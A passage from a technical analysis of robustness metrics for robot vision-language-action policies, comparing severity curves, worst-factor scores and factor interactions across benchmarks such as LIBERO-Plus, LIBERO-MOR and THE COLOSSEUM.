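| Success at the strongest level | 24.5 | 32.5 | UniVLA |

TBD-VLA has a clean success of 95.5%, so its half-success severity is the point where success falls to 47.75%. This lies between levels 1 and 2, at $1 + (62.0 - 47.75)/(62.0 - 44.0) = 1.79$, or about 8.5% of characters wrong. UniVLA has a lower clean success, so its threshold is only 39.5%, which it reaches at 9.1%. Like relative drop, this metric favors the policy with lower clean success. With a fixed threshold of 40% for both, TBD-VLA stays above it until 12.9% of characters are wrong and UniVLA until 8.8%.

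Someone choosing between the two policies needs to know how often each error level occurs. If a share $q_v$ of instructions has level-$v$ errors, expected success is $\sum_v q_v s_v$, which equals the mean over levels when the shares are equal. TBD-VLA leads UniVLA by 9.5 points at level 1 and 6.5 at level 2, but trails by 8 at level 3. If the milder errors are split evenly between levels 1 and 2, UniVLA does better only when more than half of all instructions have level-3 errors, with a quarter of their characters wrong.

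Each point on these curves comes from 200 episodes, so most of the differences are uncertain. The two means differ by about one standard error, and the gap at the strongest level is 1.8 standard errors. The differences in slope and in the evenly spaced area are larger, at about 2.6 and 2.7 standard errors, but each policy does better on one of these two metrics.

### Steep and flat curves with similar means

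*LIBERO-MOR* reports its severity curves as retention rates, meaning the success rate at each level divided by the clean success rate. Each level has 200 episodes, so one episode changes the success rate by 0.5 points. The clean rate comes from a single set of 200 episodes, used for all 66 combinations of perturbation and level, so an error in it raises or lowers all of a policy's curves together.

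Motion blur smears the image over 5, 9 or 15 pixels. The distractor instructions add one, two or three irrelevant clauses and keep the original instruction. Missing proprioception means that the policy loses the readings of the robot's own position, and ambiguous instructions lack some of the descriptive details. AVA-VLA uses the history of the task to decide which parts of the image to attend to. The scores are percentages of clean success:

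| Perturbation | Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 | 30.5 |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 0.5 | 34.4 |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Motion blur | UniVLA | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Distractor instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Distractor instruction | AVA-VLA | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
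| Distractor instruction | TBD-VLA | 70.2 | 67.0 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| Missing proprioception | TBD-VLA | 71.2 | 41.4 | 0.5 | 37.7 |
| Ambiguous instruction | TBD-VLA | 39.8 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.7 |

The last two rows show two weaknesses of TBD-VLA that depend differently on severity, although their means differ by only three points, about one standard error. With occasional gaps in its position readings, the policy keeps 71% of its clean success, but without the readings it almost never succeeds. With ambiguous instructions, it loses about 60% of its successes at the mildest level, and removing more detail makes no difference. An engineer could deal with the first weakness by making the sensor reliable, but the second is a problem even at its mildest.

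A policy that always fails also has a flat curve. When the instruction includes distracting clauses, success falls by 0.25 points per level for OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA and by 3.25 for TBD-VLA. Ranking by slope would therefore put OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, which almost never succeed, above TBD-VLA, which keeps two thirds of its successes. Mean success and success at the strongest level show that OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail.

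The half-success severity has a different problem, which is that the tested severities sometimes give only a bound on its value. TBD-VLA under motion blur is still above half of its clean success at 15 pixels, the end of the tested range, so its value is "more than 3". For OpenVLA-OFT with distracting clauses, linear interpolation between zero and one extra clause gives 0.50, but the measurements show only that the value is below 1. Entries such as "<1" and ">3" cannot be averaged, so this summary is probably better suited to a single factor than to a whole benchmark.

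Some curves fall as severity increases, as one would expect. Delaying the robot's commands by one, three or five steps lowers the success of all seven policies at each level, and at five steps they keep between 15.7% and 44.5% of their clean success.

### The first step, and curves that rise

Many of the success curves in *LIBERO-MOR* fall more between the clean test and level 1 than between levels 1 and 3. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of clean episodes but in at most 76% under any of the 22 perturbations at level 1, the mildest. Some of these perturbations are hard to see, such as JPEG compression at quality 90 (74.5%) and a 10% change in light intensity (74%). Increasing Gaussian noise fivefold from its mildest level lowers success only from 74% to 70%.

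A curve should approach the clean rate as the perturbation shrinks to zero. The gap at low severity means that either π0.5 is sensitive to almost imperceptible changes or the perturbed episodes differ from the clean ones in some other respect. Running the perturbation code at zero strength would distinguish the two. The cause matters for the area under the curve and the half-success severity, because both use the clean rate as the curve's first point. It matters for the mean over the three levels only if that mean is divided by clean success.

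Success also rises with severity surprisingly often. For OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA, 39 of the 110 curves rise at least once. Most of these rises are a few points or less and could be due to chance, since the standard error at each level is about 3.5 points.

Distractor objects are the clear exception. With one, three and five extra objects, π0.5 succeeds in 75.5%, 82.0% and 93.0% of episodes. The increase from one object to five is about five standard errors, treating the levels as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. TBD-VLA's success rises from 78.5% to 88.0%. *LIBERO-MOR* lists chance, interactions with particular tasks and accidental benefits along the arm's path as possible causes of such reversals, and suggests comparing matched episodes to find out which applies. Whatever the cause, scenes with more objects are not reliably harder here,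 and a summary that assumes the strongest level is the hardest would report π0.5's highest success rate as its worst case.

### Levels defined by which policies succeed

LIBERO-Plus has two scales, each running from 1 to 5. For sensor noise, Fei and colleagues set the levels by image-processing parameters, before any policy attempts the task. The spread of the Gaussian blur rises from 1 to 10, the radius of the motion blur from 5 to 35, and the fog density from 0.5 to 5.

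The difficulty levels of the benchmark as a whole depend on the results of four policies: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA. A task is at level 1 if all four solved it, at level 2 if three did, and so on down to level 5, which none of them solved. If $k$ of the four policies solved a task, its level is $\ell = 5 - k$. When the curve uses the same episodes that set the levels, the average success of the four policies at level $\ell$ must therefore be

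$$\frac{5-\ell}{4} = 100\%,\ 75\%,\ 50\%,\ 25\%,\ 0\%.$$

All four curves start at 100% and end at 0% by construction. The only information about the policies is in how the successes at levels 2 to 4 are divided among them.

Such a curve would appear even if all tasks were equally hard. Suppose each of the four policies succeeds on every task with probability 50%, independently of the others. By chance, one task in 16 would be placed at level 1 and one in 16 at level 5, with 25%, 37.5% and 25% at the levels between. In a plot of the same episodes, success would fall steadily from 100% at level 1 to zero at level 5, whereas in new episodes on the same tasks it would be 50% at every level.

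The levels contain information about the factors. If they come from the same episodes as the published factor rates, a factor's average level is five minus the sum of the four policies' success rates. This gives 3.9 for a changed starting pose, 3.6 for the camera, 1.8 for lighting and 1.7 for the background.

The curve is not circular for a policy outside the four, but it depends on the policy's similarity to them as well as its robustness. On the starting-pose tasks, an average of 1.06 of the four policies solved each task, so at most 53% of the tasks had two or more successes and at least 47% are at level 4 or 5. In the runs by Higham and colleagues, π0.5 failed 20.4% of the time on this factor. Even if all its failures were at those two levels, it would still succeed in more than half of its attempts there, while the four average at most 25%. The tasks at these levels were hard for four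 policies from 2025 and earlier, which is close to the objection that Wang and colleagues raised against the levels.

### How the spacing of levels changes an area

The area under a curve depends on where the levels sit on the horizontal axis. Rearranging the formula shows that it is a weighted sum of success rates in which the weight of a level between two others is

$$\frac{x_{v+1} - x_{v-1}}{2x_K},$$

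so a level counts for more when its neighbours are far away. The clean test and the strongest level each have a neighbour on one side only, and their weights are $x_1/(2x_K)$ and $(x_K - x_{K-1})/(2x_K)$.

The camera-shake perturbation in *LIBERO-MOR* has three levels, which turn the camera by up to 0.7°, 2.8° or 8.4° and shift it in the same ratio. The levels are evenly spaced when plotted by number, but when plotted by angle on an axis starting at zero, the gap between the last two takes up two thirds of the axis.

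| | Clean | 0.7° | 2.8° | 8.4° | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, success rate | 97.0 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 23.5 | – |
| GR00T-N1.7, success rate | 95.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 31.5 | – |
| Weight, evenly spaced | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | π0.5 65.1, GR00T-N1.7 64.4 |
| Weight, spaced by angle | 4.2% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 33.3% | π0.5 52.8, GR00T-N1.7 54.8 |

π0.5 has the larger area on the first axis and GR00T-N1.7 on the second. Both gaps are within sampling error, so neither policy has shown that it is more robust to camera shake. The example shows that a leaderboard based on area could change its order without any new episodes. A logarithmic axis, another natural choice for strengths that grow by multiples, has no place for the clean test at zero.

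The mean over levels depends on which strengths the designers chose just as much as the plot's axis does. OpenVLA-OFT's mean success under motion blur is 28.2% for blurs of 5, 9 and 15 pixels. For blurs of 5, 7 and 9 pixels, the mean would be about 41%, if success at 7 pixels is taken as halfway between the measured values at 5 and 9. TBD-VLA's mean would stay at about 66%. The gap between the two policies would shrink by about a third because the benchmark would no longer include the 15-pixel blur, at which OpenVLA-OFT fails.

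Some perturbations do not vary along a single physical axis. For missing proprioception, level 1 replaces 10% of the policy's readings with the previous value, while the higher levels replace 50% or 100% with zeros, so both the frequency and type of fault change after level 1. In the glass blur of Fei and colleagues, the blur and the distance pixels move increase from level 1 to level 5, but the number of passes over the image falls from three to one.

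### Levels that add new kinds of change

In LIBERO-X, a higher level means an additional kind of change, from small shifts of objects at level 1 to reworded instructions at level 5. This avoids defining difficulty by the success of particular policies. The success rates that Wang and colleagues report fall at every step:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Slope, points per level | Level 5 as % of level 1 | Level at which success halves |
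|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 | −12.4 | 28 | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 | −8.7 | 22 | 2.8 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 | −6.3 | 17 | 2.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 | −6.9 | 14 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 | −6.1 | 14 | 2.4 |

The last column uses level 1 as the starting point. π0.5 has the highest success rate at every level and keeps the largest share of its initial success, but it also has the steepest slope. Initial success limits how steep the slope can be, since a policy that starts at 29% cannot lose 47 points. OpenVLA-OFT has the gentlest slope of the five but loses half its initial success at a lower severity than the others.

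Wang and colleagues describe the average decline in success from severity level 1 to level 5 as 31.2%. This is a difference in percentage points, from 39.4% to 8.2%. The relative decline is 79%.

X-VLA is 0.7 points ahead of π0 at the first two levels and 0.7 behind at the third. Differences this small are weak evidence of which policy is better. The means over all five levels are also close, at 14.6% for X-VLA and 15.0% for π0.

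Each loss depends on the order in which the designers introduced the changes, and so does the slope. A single level can also combine tasks of different difficulty. At level 4, π0.5 succeeds in 28.9% of attempts when the scene contains objects that resemble the target, but in 7.2% when the objects are of a kind it has not seen in training. The published 24.1% for level 4 is an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks.

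### The same level for different factors

Higher severity levels are usually harder within one perturbation, but the level number is a much weaker guide to difficulty across perturbations. Saxena and colleagues found this for vision-language models. On MMBench, the mildest glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average over nine models, while darkening the image at the highest severity lowered it by 1.6. The conference version of their paper reports the same mismatch for 15 models.

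Glass blur even does less damage as its severity increases. The average drop for the Qwen3-VL models was 7.0 points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one, and the InternVL3.5 models showed the same pattern with larger drops. Enlarging the image does more damage at higher severity, as expected, with drops of 2.3, 13.1 and 28.7 points for Qwen3-VL. JPEG compression at the highest setting lowers the same models' scores by only 0.3 points.

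Saxena and colleagues count a corruption as a violation if its drop shrinks from low to middle or from middle to high severity. They also calculate the rank correlation between severity and drop, and report many violations and weak to moderate correlations, especially on MMMU-Pro. Corruptions with almost no effect do poorly on both tests. If three drops differ only by chance, five of their six possible orders count as violations. Saxena and colleagues note that fixed random seeds make the corrupted images reproducible, but a different sample of questions could still reverse two nearly equal drops.

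On MMBench, severity predicts damage on average. Of the 378 combinations of model and corruption at each level, 80% lost no more than one point at low severity, 48% at middle severity and 25% at high severity. The number that lost more than ten points rose from two at low severity to nine at middle and 38 at high. Severity is therefore useful for predicting damage across a large group of corruptions, but a poor guide to whether a particular mild corruption does less damage than a particular strong one.

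Robot policies show the same problem. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applied the five LIBERO-Plus image corruptions at severity 5 while the robot was carrying out one of LIBERO's ten long tasks. Each cell below comes from 200 episodes with the unmodified policy.

| Success rate, % | Clean | Motion blur | Gaussian blur | Zoom blur | Glass blur | Fog |
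|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 71.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 40.0 | 78.0 |

At the same nominal severity, success across the five corruptions ranges from 25% to 63% for SmolVLA and from 40% to 78% for GR00T-N1.7. Adjusting the parameters to make every corruption equally hard for SmolVLA would not make them equally hard for GR00T-N1.7. Glass blur is the second mildest corruption for SmolVLA but the most damaging for GR00T-N1.7, while fog hardly affects GR00T-N1.7 but reduces SmolVLA's successes by about a third.

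Physical units do not make the levels comparable between benchmarks either. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GR00T-N1.7 kept 94% of its clean success under motion blur with a radius of 35 pixels. In *LIBERO-MOR*, it kept 56% with a blur of only 15 pixels. The tests use different tasks and trained checkpoints, and Lee and colleagues' episodes begin with clean images. The camera images may also differ in size, and the same number of pixels covers less of the scene in a larger image.

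## Worst-factor scores and the failures that averages hide

Combining the severities gives a benchmark one success rate per factor. Most benchmarks average these rates, so a policy that never succeeds under one factor can still have a fairly high average. Scores based on the lowest rates expose such a failure, but they are noisier and depend more on which factors the benchmark includes.

### Two policies with the same average

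Suppose two policies both succeed in 95% of clean episodes. One, the even policy, succeeds 70% of the time under each of seven perturbation factors. The other, the uneven policy, succeeds 81.7% of the time under six of the factors and never under the seventh, say a moved camera.

Let $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(K)}$ be the success rates on $K$ factors, sorted from lowest to highest. The worst-factor success is $s_{(1)}$. The mean of the worst $k$ factors and the geometric mean are

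$$W_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}, \qquad G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{K} s_{(i)}\right)^{1/K}.$$

$W_k$ is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst share of outcomes. It equals the minimum when $k=1$ and the ordinary mean when $k=K$. One can also count the factors on which a policy's success rate falls below a threshold, here 50%. To compute the mCE, this example uses a reference policy that fails 60% of the time on every factor.

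| Score | Even policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Relative drop | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| mCE with a uniform reference | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Worst-factor success | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of the worst two | 70.0 | 40.9 |
| Geometric mean | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Factors below 50% | 0 | 1 |

Mean success, relative drop and mCE do not distinguish between the policies. With equal clean success and a uniform reference, relative drop and mCE only rescale the mean. The other four scores all favour the even policy.

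Suppose two policies have the same average success rate across seven factors, but one succeeds 70% of the time under each factor and the other always fails when the camera is misplaced. Whether they should get the same score depends on how conditions vary in use. If a robot meets the seven factors equally often, changing from one episode to the next, both policies succeed equally often. But a camera mounted in the wrong place usually stays there. In a workshop with such a camera, the second policy never works, while the first still succeeds 70% of the time.

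The geometric mean uses every factor, but it is very sensitive near zero. If the uneven policy succeeded 1% of the time with a moved camera, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 43.6. In a test with 25 episodes per factor, a policy with a true rate of 1% scores zero about 78% of the time, so whether the geometric mean is zero would depend largely on chance. Testers can avoid this by adding a small constant to every rate, but the result then depends on the constant.

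### The same scores on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR

The table applies these scores to the main LIBERO-Plus results. The last row is OpenVLA-OFT after training on perturbed scenes.

| Policy | Published total | Worst factor | Mean of the worst two | Geometric mean | Factors below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 31.9 (robot) | 44.2 | 67.9 | 1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 68.4 | 31.2 (robot) | 43.2 | 66.7 | 1 |
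| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 67.9 | 21.7 (robot) | 38.7 | 64.1 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 61.6 | 21.6 (robot) | 41.3 | 58.5 | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 55.8 | 10.4 (camera) | 24.6 | 49.3 | 3 |
| π0 | 53.6 | 6.0 (robot) | 9.9 | 40.6 | 2 |
| UniVLA | 42.9 | 1.8 (camera) | 11.5 | 30.0 | 4 |
| Trained on perturbed scenes | 79.5 | 30.3 (robot) | 54.0 | 76.2 | 1 |

π0 succeeds in more than half of all episodes but in only 6.0% of those with a changed starting pose. UniVLA's total of 42.9% similarly includes a rate of 1.8% with a moved camera. A reader who sees only the totals would not expect either failure.

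The policy trained on perturbed scenes beats OpenVLA-OFT by ten points in total score, but its worst-factor score is 1.6 points lower. That gap is about one standard error of the difference, so the two policies are roughly level on this measure. The retrained policy leads by 9.8 points on the mean of the two worst factors, because it scores 77.6% on its second-worst factor, layout, while OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4% on its own, camera.

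The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Fei and colleagues compare their policy with OpenVLA-OFT_m, which succeeds in 21.7% of episodes with a changed starting pose. Against that baseline, the worst factor improved by 8.6 points, more than five standard errors.

The geometric mean ranks all eight policies in the same order as the total, so it adds little on this benchmark. The mean of the worst two puts UniVLA 1.6 points ahead of π0, although π0 leads by 10.7 points in the total. The threshold count is coarse. OpenVLA-OFT_w succeeded in 49.9% of its 1,601 attempts under sensor noise, and two more successes would have reduced its count from three to two.

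*LIBERO-MOR* averages over 22 perturbations, so each has less influence on the overall figure. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 52.6% of its clean success overall and AVA-VLA keeps 52.3%, but both almost always fail when the instruction contains irrelevant clauses. OpenVLA-OFT keeps about 65% under other changes to the instruction. If it kept 65% with irrelevant clauses, its overall figure would rise by only three points.

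Averaging over policies can also hide failures. *LIBERO-MOR* ranks covering part of the image as the most damaging perturbation, with an average retention rate of 32.7% across the seven policies, compared with 48.5% for irrelevant clauses. But irrelevant clauses make two of the policies fail almost completely. Individual policies keep between 0.4% and 71.7% of their success with irrelevant clauses, and between 22.8% and 44.2% when part of the image is covered.

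### How the choice of factors sets the minimum

A worst-factor score depends only on a policy's weakest factor, so improvements on the other six factors in LIBERO-Plus do not change it. It can also make policies with very different totals look nearly equal. OpenVLA and NORA have worst factors of 0.8% and 2.2%, but their totals are 15.6% and 39.0%.

Adding a factor to a benchmark can lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. OpenVLA-OFT's lowest success rate across the seven factors of LIBERO-Plus is 31.9%. In *LIBERO-MOR*, it succeeded in about two of 600 episodes (0.3%) when the instructions contained irrelevant clauses. The test protocols differ, but *LIBERO-MOR* also has a longer list of perturbations, which gave the policy more chances to fail. Minimums from benchmarks with different factors are therefore not comparable.

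Splitting a factor has the same effect. Fei and colleagues also divide each factor by LIBERO suite, which gives 28 cells instead of seven. The minimum then falls from 31.9% to 25.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 21.6% to 12.0% for π0-FAST. Some of the failures this reveals are large. For example, π0-FAST's rate of 73.2% under changed lighting includes 95.3% on the Goal suite and 37.0% on the Spatial suite. Reporting such a cell is useful, but a minimum over 28 cells is a harsher test than a minimum over seven.

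The minimum also depends on how strong the perturbations are, so designers can push it to zero by making one factor strong enough. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the movement commands of π0. With noise at 2.5% of the allowed range, the policy succeeded in 52.4% of episodes, and at 5% it always failed. That increase would drop the minimum to zero but change an average over many factors only slightly.

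### Why the minimum is biased downwards

A measured success rate can be above or below the true rate. Averaging over factors partly cancels these errors, but the minimum takes the lowest measured rate, which may be low because of bad luck as well as difficulty. When several factors have similar true rates, the measured minimum is therefore below the true minimum on average.

Suppose a policy has a true success rate $s$ on each of $K$ factors, and testers run $n$ independent episodes per factor. The expected minimum is approximately

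$$\mathbb{E}[\min_f \hat{s}_f] \approx s - e_K\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

where $\hat{s}_f$ is the measured rate on factor $f$ and $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For seven factors, $e_K$ is about 1.35, and for 14 it is about 1.70. The following values are for 14 factors with a true rate of 50% each.

| Episodes per factor | Standard error | Expected minimum | Expected mean of the worst two |
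|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 46.2 | 46.7 |

THE COLOSSEUM uses all three episode counts: 25 for one task under one factor, 100 for object friction and 500 for a factor that applies to every task. Two equally good policies could therefore appear 13 points apart if one team ran 25 episodes per factor and the other ran 500. Within one benchmark, factors with fewer episodes are more likely to have the lowest success rate by chance. Averaging the worst two reduces the bias only slightly.

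The bias also lowers the scores of even policies more than those of uneven ones. With 25 episodes per factor, the even policy in the earlier example would have an expected minimum of about 58%, 12 points below its true rate, while the uneven policy would have a minimum of zero. The bias almost disappears when one factor is much worse than the others. This is the case for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, where the robot factor is 24 points below the next-worst factor and the standard error is about one point.

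The simplest correction is to find the factor with the lowest rate, test it again on fresh episodes and report only the new result. If all 14 true rates are 50%, the second test has an expected value of 50%, and with 200 new episodes its standard error is 3.5 points. This takes far fewer episodes than running 200 for every factor. The new episodes need new scenes or new random perturbations, because repeating a fixed set of tasks would reproduce much of the same chance error. On a fixed benchmark such as LIBERO-Plus, testers could choose the worst factor with half of the tasks and measure it with the other half.

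Fresh episodes give an unbiased estimate for the chosen factor, which may not be the worst one. If 13 factors have a true success rate of 50% and one has 40%, one of the 13 will often score lowest in a first round of 25 episodes per factor. The second result will then be, on average, ten points above the true worst-factor rate. A larger first round makes this mistake rarer.

Testers can also report a lower limit on the worst-factor success rate. They calculate a 95% lower confidence limit for each factor and take the smallest. This cannot be higher than the limit for the truly worst factor, so it is a valid 95% limit for the true minimum, however many factors there are. With 500 episodes per factor and a measured minimum of 46%, the limit would be about 42%. This supports a claim such as "at least 40% on every tested factor", which is often what a buyer wants to know.

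### Worst-group accuracy in image and text classification

Researchers who study classifiers call the same idea worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied models that rely on a misleading shortcut. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network can therefore classify most images correctly from the background.

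Each combination of bird type and background forms a group, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group:

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 97.3 | 60.0 |
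| Standard, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO, full length | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The two networks whose training stopped early differ by 0.6 points in average accuracy but by 79 points in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO alone did not help on photographs of celebrities, where the rare group was men with blond hair. Fully trained networks reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy with or without it. They classified almost every training image correctly, so group DRO had almost no training loss left to reduce in the worst group. Stopping training early prevented this, and group DRO then reached 88.3% on the worst group.

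The group DRO formula also gives the best argument for the minimum as a score. Sagawa and colleagues define the worst case as the highest loss over all possible mixtures of the groups, and show that this equals the loss of the single worst group. For robot factors, with weights $w_f$ that are not negative and add up to one, the corresponding statement is

$$\min_{w}\sum_f w_f s_f = \min_f s_f.$$

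If every perturbed episode involves exactly one of the tested factors, at the tested strengths, then the expected success rate is at least the minimum score, however often each factor occurs. If, in addition, no factor makes up more than half of the episodes, the expected success rate is also at least the mean of the two worst scores. For the policy trained on perturbed scenes, these lower bounds are 30.3% and 54.0%. A buyer who knows that the robot will rarely start from an unusual pose can reasonably use the higher figure.

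A network can generalize much worse on small groups than on large ones. In one of the Waterbirds networks, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy on the smallest group and 1.0 point below on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a penalty of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant, so that training focuses more on small groups. A similar penalty would be wrong for a test score, because a minimum over noisy measurements is already too low on average.

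A low worst-group score can also mean that the group is hard for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, addresses this by comparing performance on the changed data with performance in a matching setting without the change. Creating that setting often required modifying the official data splits, case by case. In manipulation, the closest equivalent is to train a policy on the perturbation itself, as Pumacay and colleagues did with PerAct.

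### A search for the most harmful perturbation

Training methods can also concentrate on the perturbations that harm a policy most. Guo and colleagues tested π0 on LIBERO under 17 perturbations of the images, the instructions, the scene and the robot's movements, then fine-tuned it with a method called RobustVLA, part of which uses a multi-armed bandit. The name refers to a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide their money between the machine that has paid best so far and those they have barely tried.

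In RobustVLA, the slot machines are types of input perturbation, such as image noise or reworded instructions. At training step $n$, the algorithm chooses the type $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has already chosen type $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how much it explores. The payout $r_i$ is the increase in training loss that the perturbation causes, so the first term favours harmful perturbations. The second term favours those the algorithm has rarely tried. After each choice, the policy trains to produce the original action despite the perturbation.

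The loss is a proxy for the success rate, which would be too slow to measure at every step. In a pilot study, Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the two. RobustVLA also trains against worst-case noise in the actions, using a separate loss term that the bandit doesn't control.

Readers can calculate the worst-case scores from the published table. Here, input perturbations change what the policy sees or reads, while the other six perturbations act on the robot's movements.

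| Policy | Average of 17 | Worst perturbation | Worst input perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 62.6 | 20.8 (dead pixels) | 20.8 |
| π0 trained on random input perturbations | 61.8 | 27.6 (constant error in the actions) | 54.0 |
| RobustVLA without the bandit | 69.3 | 35.9 (Gaussian action noise) | 62.3 |
| RobustVLA | 76.6 | 36.0 (Gaussian action noise) | 69.5 |

The bandit raised average success by 7.3 points but worst-factor success by only 0.1. This is expected, because the worst remaining perturbation affects the actions and the bandit can choose only among inputs. On the worst input perturbation, success rose by 7.2 points. A benchmark that reported only the minimum would miss nearly all of the bandit's benefit.

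Training on random input perturbations shows the opposite pattern. It lowered π0's average by 0.8 points but raised its worst-factor success by 6.8 points, mainly by making the policy better at handling dead pixels. Despite its higher minimum, the resulting policy does worse than π0 on 11 of the 17 perturbations. A caveat to all of these results is that the training used many of the same kinds of perturbation as the test.

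### Several factors at once

The worst-factor score is a lower bound on the success rate only if perturbations occur one at a time. A real kitchen can have a different table, dim light and a displaced camera at once, and the success rate can then be far below the worst-factor score.

THE COLOSSEUM measures this directly by testing with all factors together, which cut the learned policies' success by at least 75%. The averages below come from Pumacay and colleagues' per-task results, and the worst-factor score is the lowest among the seven factors that apply to all 20 tasks.

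| Policy | Clean success | Worst single factor | All factors together | Prediction from multiplied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 34.5 | 23.2 (table texture) | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| RVT | 43.6 | 18.8 (distractor objects) | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With all factors active, both policies succeed only about a third as often as under their worst single factor. The last column predicts this success rate by multiplying clean success by the retention rates for the seven factors. The prediction is close to the measured values, although it omits the factors that apply to only some of the tasks. Most of these would lower it. Many moderate losses are therefore enough to explain the drop, and neither the minimum nor the mean of the worst two can show their combined effect.

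However, a test that changes everything at once is a poor way to rank policies. VoxPoser scores 6.0%, within 1.2 points of both policies, although it solves only two of the tasks. Each rate has a standard error of about one point.

The best evidence on pairs of factors comes from Fei and colleagues, who tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six factors, with 2,000 trials per pair. The table's prediction for each pair is the product of the two single-factor success rates divided by the clean rate of 97.1%. This assumes that each factor removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present.

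| Factors | Harder factor alone | Predicted together | Measured together | Change from the harder factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and robot | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 | −51% |
| Robot and noise | 39.1 | 28.8 | 22.2 | −43% |
| Layout and camera | 57.3 | 42.3 | 36.0 | −37% |
| Background and camera | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 | −34% |
| Light and noise | 71.5 | 60.5 | 54.0 | −24% |
| Background and light | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 | −18% |

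Changing the camera and the starting pose together gives a success rate of 19.1%, about half the rate for the starting pose alone. All 15 pairs of factors give success rates 18% to 51% lower than the harder factor alone, and all are also lower than predicted. Background changes alone reduce success by only about 11 points, but adding them to a moved camera removes a third of the remaining successes.

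Fei and colleagues measure the interaction differently. They calculate the covariance between the two perturbations among successful episodes, and they call it the compositionality gap. With $s_{11}$ for success under both perturbations, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for success under one, and $s_{00}$ for clean success, the gap is negative exactly when

$$s_{11} < \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}},$$

which is the comparison between the measured and predicted columns above. Their significance tests give a p-value below 0.05 for 12 of the 15 pairs. The exceptions are light with layout, light with background and light with the starting pose.

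These results differ sharply from those of Factor World, where adding an easier factor to a harder one usually made little difference. The two benchmarks use different policies, tasks and strengths of perturbation, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. Until that is known, a policy's score on its worst single factor can't be treated as a lower limit on its score when factors are combined.

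Testing every combination is impractical. Seven factors have 127 combinations, including 21 pairs, and 14 factors have 16,383. The lowest rate among so many combinations would also be biased downward much more than the lowest rate among single factors. A more practical option is to test each policy's two worst factors together. For OpenVLA-OFT, these were the camera and the starting pose, and that pair was the worst of the 15.

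## How factor weights change the ranking of policies

A worst-factor score puts all the weight on one factor, while an average spreads it over several. Even a plain average has weights. They come from the number of tasks per factor, how the designers divided the factors, or the choice of reference policy, and often nobody chose them as weights.

### Pooled and equal-weight means

A benchmark with $n_f$ episodes under factor $f$ can report either of two means:

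$$S_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_f \frac{n_f}{\sum_g n_g}\, s_f, \qquad S_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_f s_f.$$

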